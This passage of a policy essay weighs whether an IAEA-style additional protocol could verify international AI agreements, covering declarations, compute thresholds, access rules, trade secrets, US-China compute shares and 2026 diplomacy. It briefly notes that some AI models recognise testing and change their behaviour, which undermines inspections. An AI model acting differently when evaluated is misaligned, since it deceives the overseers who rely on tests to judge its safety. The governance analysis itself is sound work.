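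A treaty among some of the Agency's members could not change the Statute for the rest, who might object to paying for the work or to diverting inspectors they needed elsewhere. The parties could reduce these objections by paying all the costs themselves. They could also hire their own inspectors and ask the Agency only for advice on matters such as seals, sampling plans and the protection of secrets. Such advice would be much easier to defend than AI inspections in the Agency's name.

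Lawyers could also disagree about how much the Agency's own conduct would count. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can affect a treaty's meaning if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. In the WHO case the Court found no such practice, because a single resolution, passed over opposition as soon as the issue arose, was not enough. The position might be different if every IAEA member accepted AI inspections for years without protest, though probably nobody would then bring a challenge.

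Governments disagree about how strict the rule should be. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a legal study of the WHO case, describes sharp differences among the participating states. Some thought that an organisation existed only to carry out the tasks its founders had spelled out, with implied powers limited to what was absolutely necessary. On that view, even a protocol on reactor software might need careful justification. A lawyer who reads implied powers more broadly would easily allow that protocol and might also accept an AI treaty focused on nuclear weapons design.

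The Agency has no general power over AI today on any reasonable reading. If the Board claimed one by majority vote, a state would have a good legal argument for keeping inspectors out of its data centres. Iran and North Korea have resisted inspectors with much weaker arguments.

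## Would the states that matter for AI opt in, and what would a protocol ask of them?

No existing treaty limits how states build AI, so an AI protocol would need a new agreement to supplement. Writers on AI governance have designed such agreements using parts of the IAEA's system, in enough detail to suggest what a protocol might contain. The harder problem is getting the United States and China to join. They have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would have little to inspect without them.

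### What AI writers borrow from the IAEA

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that IAEA staff use to evaluate a state, and discusses three in detail. The IAEA keeps a database of news reports, scientific papers and company announcements, and she rates an AI version highly feasible because researchers could build one without anybody's permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states send the IAEA more trade data than required. AI companies already do something similar when they publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. She gives a low rating to an inventory of every chip and server in a data centre, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

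Krawec does not discuss the additional protocol itself, but by her ratings, the tools that AI governance could adopt soonest rely on public information or on what companies choose to disclose. A protocol would add compulsory declarations, which are the hardest to obtain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Organisations would declare their large groups of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would check that these declarations were correct, meaning the declared work happened as described, and complete, meaning nobody ran undeclared work or hid other chips. They would also have to check that the declared work followed the rules, since a company could honestly report a model that had failed a required safety test. A correct and complete nuclear declaration is nearly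 enough to show that a state is not making a bomb, but a correct and complete AI declaration mainly identifies the models inspectors need to examine.

An international AI agency could start small, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and INFCIRC/153 came more than a decade after the agency's founding. In Belfield's plan, government institutes would test new models and then pool their methods. Governments would agree on common standards at summits, and the AI agency would check compliance, at first by comparing published documents. It would inspect data centres last.

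Belfield is right that the IAEA's powers grew in stages, but the largest step followed the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. Later steps also do not always build on earlier ones. Belfield's plan depends on the network of government AI institutes, which has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the most ambitious of these proposals. It would ban AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

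Its Article XIV separates the treaty's purposes from its technical details. The new agency's staff could change definitions and inspection methods with a majority vote of a 15-member council. Every party would have to accept a change to the purposes or the voting rules, but 90 days of silence would count as acceptance if the council had recommended the change. The IAEA Board has a similar power over the protocol's annexes, but the council's power would be much broader because it could also redefine which AI research the treaty forbids.

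The draft is hardly an opt-in arrangement. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. As a last resort, they could use force against any state building superintelligence, whether or not it had signed.

### What an AI protocol would ask states to declare

Suppose some governments have founded a new inspection body, which would avoid the legal difficulties of using the IAEA. Each has signed a base agreement promising to test very large AI models before releasing them and to keep the computation used for training below an agreed limit. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

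Under an AI protocol, each state would declare its large data centres, who owns them and how many AI chips they hold. It would also declare large training runs before they begin. Exporting states would report sales of advanced chips, and importing states would confirm them, as they do for nuclear equipment. The superintelligence draft sets a deadline of 120 days for the first register of chips and requires an update every 90 days, while the nuclear protocol allows 180 days for the first declaration and then requires mostly yearly updates.

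The nuclear protocol was designed for governments that already licensed their nuclear plants and knew who ran them. Governments know less about AI chips, because a customer in one country can rent chips in another from a company based in a third. An AI protocol would have to specify who must report each fact. The state where a data center is located could declare the chips, and the cloud company could declare its largest customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that such duties would also help assign blame, since a provider that failed to report an obvious violation would look complicit.

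Export reports could work better for chips than for nuclear equipment. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of the most advanced chips, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But a registry would not show where a finished model went, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them without shipping anything. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

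### Access on a question or inconsistency

The nuclear protocol's two tests would carry over fairly well to AI. Inspectors could visit any declared data centre on a selective basis, but they would need a question or inconsistency to resolve before visiting other places.

Simple arithmetic could reveal an inconsistency. Arvania, the invented country from earlier sections, declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit of computing power. These chips could do 1.8 million chip-days of work in a 90-day quarter, but Arvania's declared uses add up to only 1.56 million.

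undeclared work = 20,000 × 90 − 1,560,000 = 240,000 chip-days

An H100 can do about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day at top speed. At a third of that speed, the chips could have done nearly 7 × 10^24 operations in the missing chip-days, about seven times the superintelligence draft's limit of 10^24 for a single training run. But the chips may have stood idle, so the inspection body would first ask Arvania to explain the gap, and would request access if the explanation did not account for it.

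Speed matters more in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. Inspectors found uranium at Iranian sites many years after Iran had cleared them, but a company could erase the records of a training run in an afternoon. An AI protocol should therefore require a state to preserve records from the moment it receives a request. It also needs a deadline for granting access, which the nuclear protocol lacks. The superintelligence draft sets a 24-hour deadline and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

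The draft is also weaker because a majority of its council must approve each inspection of a suspected site, and no state would face more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. In the nuclear protocol, the Secretariat decides whether a question exists, so a suspected state cannot collect votes against a visit. An AI protocol would do better to copy the nuclear rule.

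Inspectors would also be less certain of their findings. Rost points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Inspectors could check how much computation a company had used, which is measurable like the material covered by nuclear safeguards, much more easily than a promise to build only safe models.

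Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a closer investigation. If doubts remained, the inspection body could ask for more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, ask the state to switch off the chips during the inquiry. A protocol could include this sequence so that governments would not have to choose between ignoring a finding and treating it as a breach.

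### Protecting trade secrets

Managed access in a nuclear plant usually works because the company can hide its secrets and still show inspectors the evidence they need. In an AI company the evidence may itself be the secret, because inspectors may need to examine the model's weights, training data or code, and anyone who copies the weights has the product.

The protocol could deal with this by limiting what information leaves the building. Baker and colleagues describe arrangements in which the inspected party and the inspectors agree on a test in advance, run it on equipment that both trust, and release only a little information, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The state could control how the test ran, provided the inspectors could still answer their question from the result, a condition the nuclear protocol also sets.

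Companies might still object. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the treaty that bans biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to lose, and the equipment that would reassure them is still largely under development.

### Thresholds that the governing body could change

An annex would set how much computation or how many chips bring a training run or data centre under the protocol. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, is based on physics and changes little, but the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve. A number written into the treaty itself would therefore soon be out of date.

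Writers disagree widely about how much training compute should trigger oversight. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the common trigger for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise, so that it catches only the few largest models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24, a hundredth of that level, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the most advanced AI work.

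The superintelligence draft would allow such an annex to change quickly. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's head could alter a threshold immediately for 30 days. To keep the change, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Ten of its 15 members make a quorum, so six governments could decide, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. Scher and colleagues instead propose a council that begins with only those two countries, because a rule is easier to change when few governments control it.

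The nuclear annexes have stayed frozen because nobody wants to start the process of changing them, and neither arrangement solves that problem. A fixed yearly review would help, since no government would have to call for it. Governments might also accept changes more readily if the changes applied only to new training runs, so that a vote could not outlaw a run halfway through.

### Who has the computing power

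*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI on the world's GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that train and run AI models. The United States had about three-quarters of their total performance, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries the remaining tenth. The shares may have changed since, but a third country would need enormous growth to come close to either leader.

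A protocol covers what is on a state's territory, so these shares give a rough idea of what inspectors could reach.

| Which of the two joins | Coverage if every other state joins | Coverage if no other state joins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0% |
| China only | 25% | 15% |
| United States only | 85% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 90% |

If neither the United States nor China joined, the protocol could look successful while covering very little. Gomes also reports that cloud companies offer GPUs to the public at 49 locations in those two countries and 52 in the rest of the world. Inspectors could therefore have half of these locations on their list and still miss nearly all the largest training runs.

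China has little reason to join alone, because it would accept limits while a rival with five times its computing power accepted none. If the United States joined alone, the protocol would cover most of the world's chips, but American companies would have to open their data centres to inspectors while their Chinese competitors did not. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A protocol that only required tests would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than a pause, but American companies would still object that their Chinese competitors were exempt.

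If the United States and China both joined, inspectors could reach 90 per cent of the computing power even if nobody else took part. The remaining tenth would matter more with time. By the same 2025 estimate, if the two countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect that the two could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and computing power, or by imposing sanctions if necessary.

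These percentages hold only if states accept full protocols. In 1997 the nuclear-weapon states chose their own terms. The United States kept an exclusion for national security, and China agreed mainly to report exports. An AI protocol on those terms could nominally cover 90 per cent of the world's computing power while Chinese data centres stayed closed to inspectors and the United States excluded any of its own that did military work.

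The nuclear protocol could be effective despite these exceptions because its main purpose was to find secret weapons work in states that had promised not to do any. With AI, the most advanced work takes place in the two countries most likely to ask for exceptions.

### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

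The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which had earned trust because governments held their makers to account. This comes close to asking for international verification, but Guterres has no power to create it.

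The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security imposes few obligations. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth. The declaration, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

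The United States has preferred its own arrangement. In September company leaders signed the White House Accord with President Donald Trump, an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported.

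Google and Meta have accepted outside auditors under an American agreement after staying out of the international one. They may object more to who does the checking than to being checked. That would suit a protocol in which national auditors did most of the checking and international inspectors tested the results, much as the IAEA relies on national accounting systems. But the American agreement is voluntary and creates no duty to any other government.

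### The case for opt-in

A protocol could begin with whichever governments were willing and spread from there, as the nuclear protocol did. A group like the Paris signatories would cover few of the largest data centres, but it could write the rules, train inspectors and find out which clauses fail.

An early start would also give governments a text to work from after a crisis, as Committee 24 had after Iraq. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that led to fast cooperation, in the first case between rivals. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, a protocol already working in twenty countries would be far more useful than a proposal.

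Supporters can also make chip sales conditional on joining. Belfield proposes that exporters sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states whose rules an international agency has approved. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, so a small group could enforce the condition. Buyers could not avoid it for long by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

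The condition would probably work on importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates accepted an additional protocol in return for access to nuclear technology. The condition would not work on the United States, which leads the group of suppliers. China already faces export controls and has its own chip designers, including Huawei. It might see the offer, like those controls, as an attempt to preserve an American lead. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy for much the same reason, according to one of the studies Hatz reviews.

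Smuggling also weakens the condition, especially if the compute threshold is low. Gomes cites an American case in which one network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the superintelligence draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy roughly 5,000 chips. Running at a third of top speed, those chips would pass 10^24 operations in about a week but would need almost two years to reach 10^26.

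Voluntary rules can also become expected practice. Krawec notes that system cards have become standard among the leading AI companies since 2019. Many governments now treat an additional protocol as the normal level of nuclear inspection, although a state that firmly objects can ignore this expectation for decades, as Brazil and Egypt have.

### The case against opt-in

Rost observes that the states of most concern can decline the IAEA's most intrusive inspections, because the additional protocol is voluntary. Voluntary participation would weaken AI inspections more. Most states without a nuclear protocol have little nuclear industry, so inspectors miss little there. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI protocol, nearly everything worth inspecting would be outside it.

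Supporters can reply that the United States and China, unlike a government hiding a bomb programme, each have reason to worry about what the other is building. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can confirm that rivals are doing the same. Each government could therefore want to inspect the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they verified each other's compliance with arms agreements.

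So far the two governments have not acted on that interest. The study that Hatz cites on the Baruch Plan also argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. Governments do not yet agree to that extent about AI. Even American companies are divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor an agreement, concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

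Opt-in would also be slow. The American nuclear protocol took more than ten years to come into force, and the European Union's took almost six. AI can change a great deal in that time. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as it had used for GPT-2 in 2019. A protocol signed in 2019 might not have come into force until after GPT-4's release.

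Some of this delay is avoidable. States can apply a protocol provisionally from the day they sign, and the thresholds in its annex can change without new ratifications. Companies could start sending declarations before any parliament voted. But a government can end provisional application by giving notice, and Iran has twice stopped applying its nuclear protocol. A state falling behind in AI would be tempted to do the same.

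The order may therefore have to differ from 1997, when the Board approved a model text for all states and dealt with the holdouts later. An AI protocol could start as a trial among willing states, but it could not limit the most advanced AI until the United States and China had agreed on rules for each other. Once both were under inspection, other governments could opt in to the same text.
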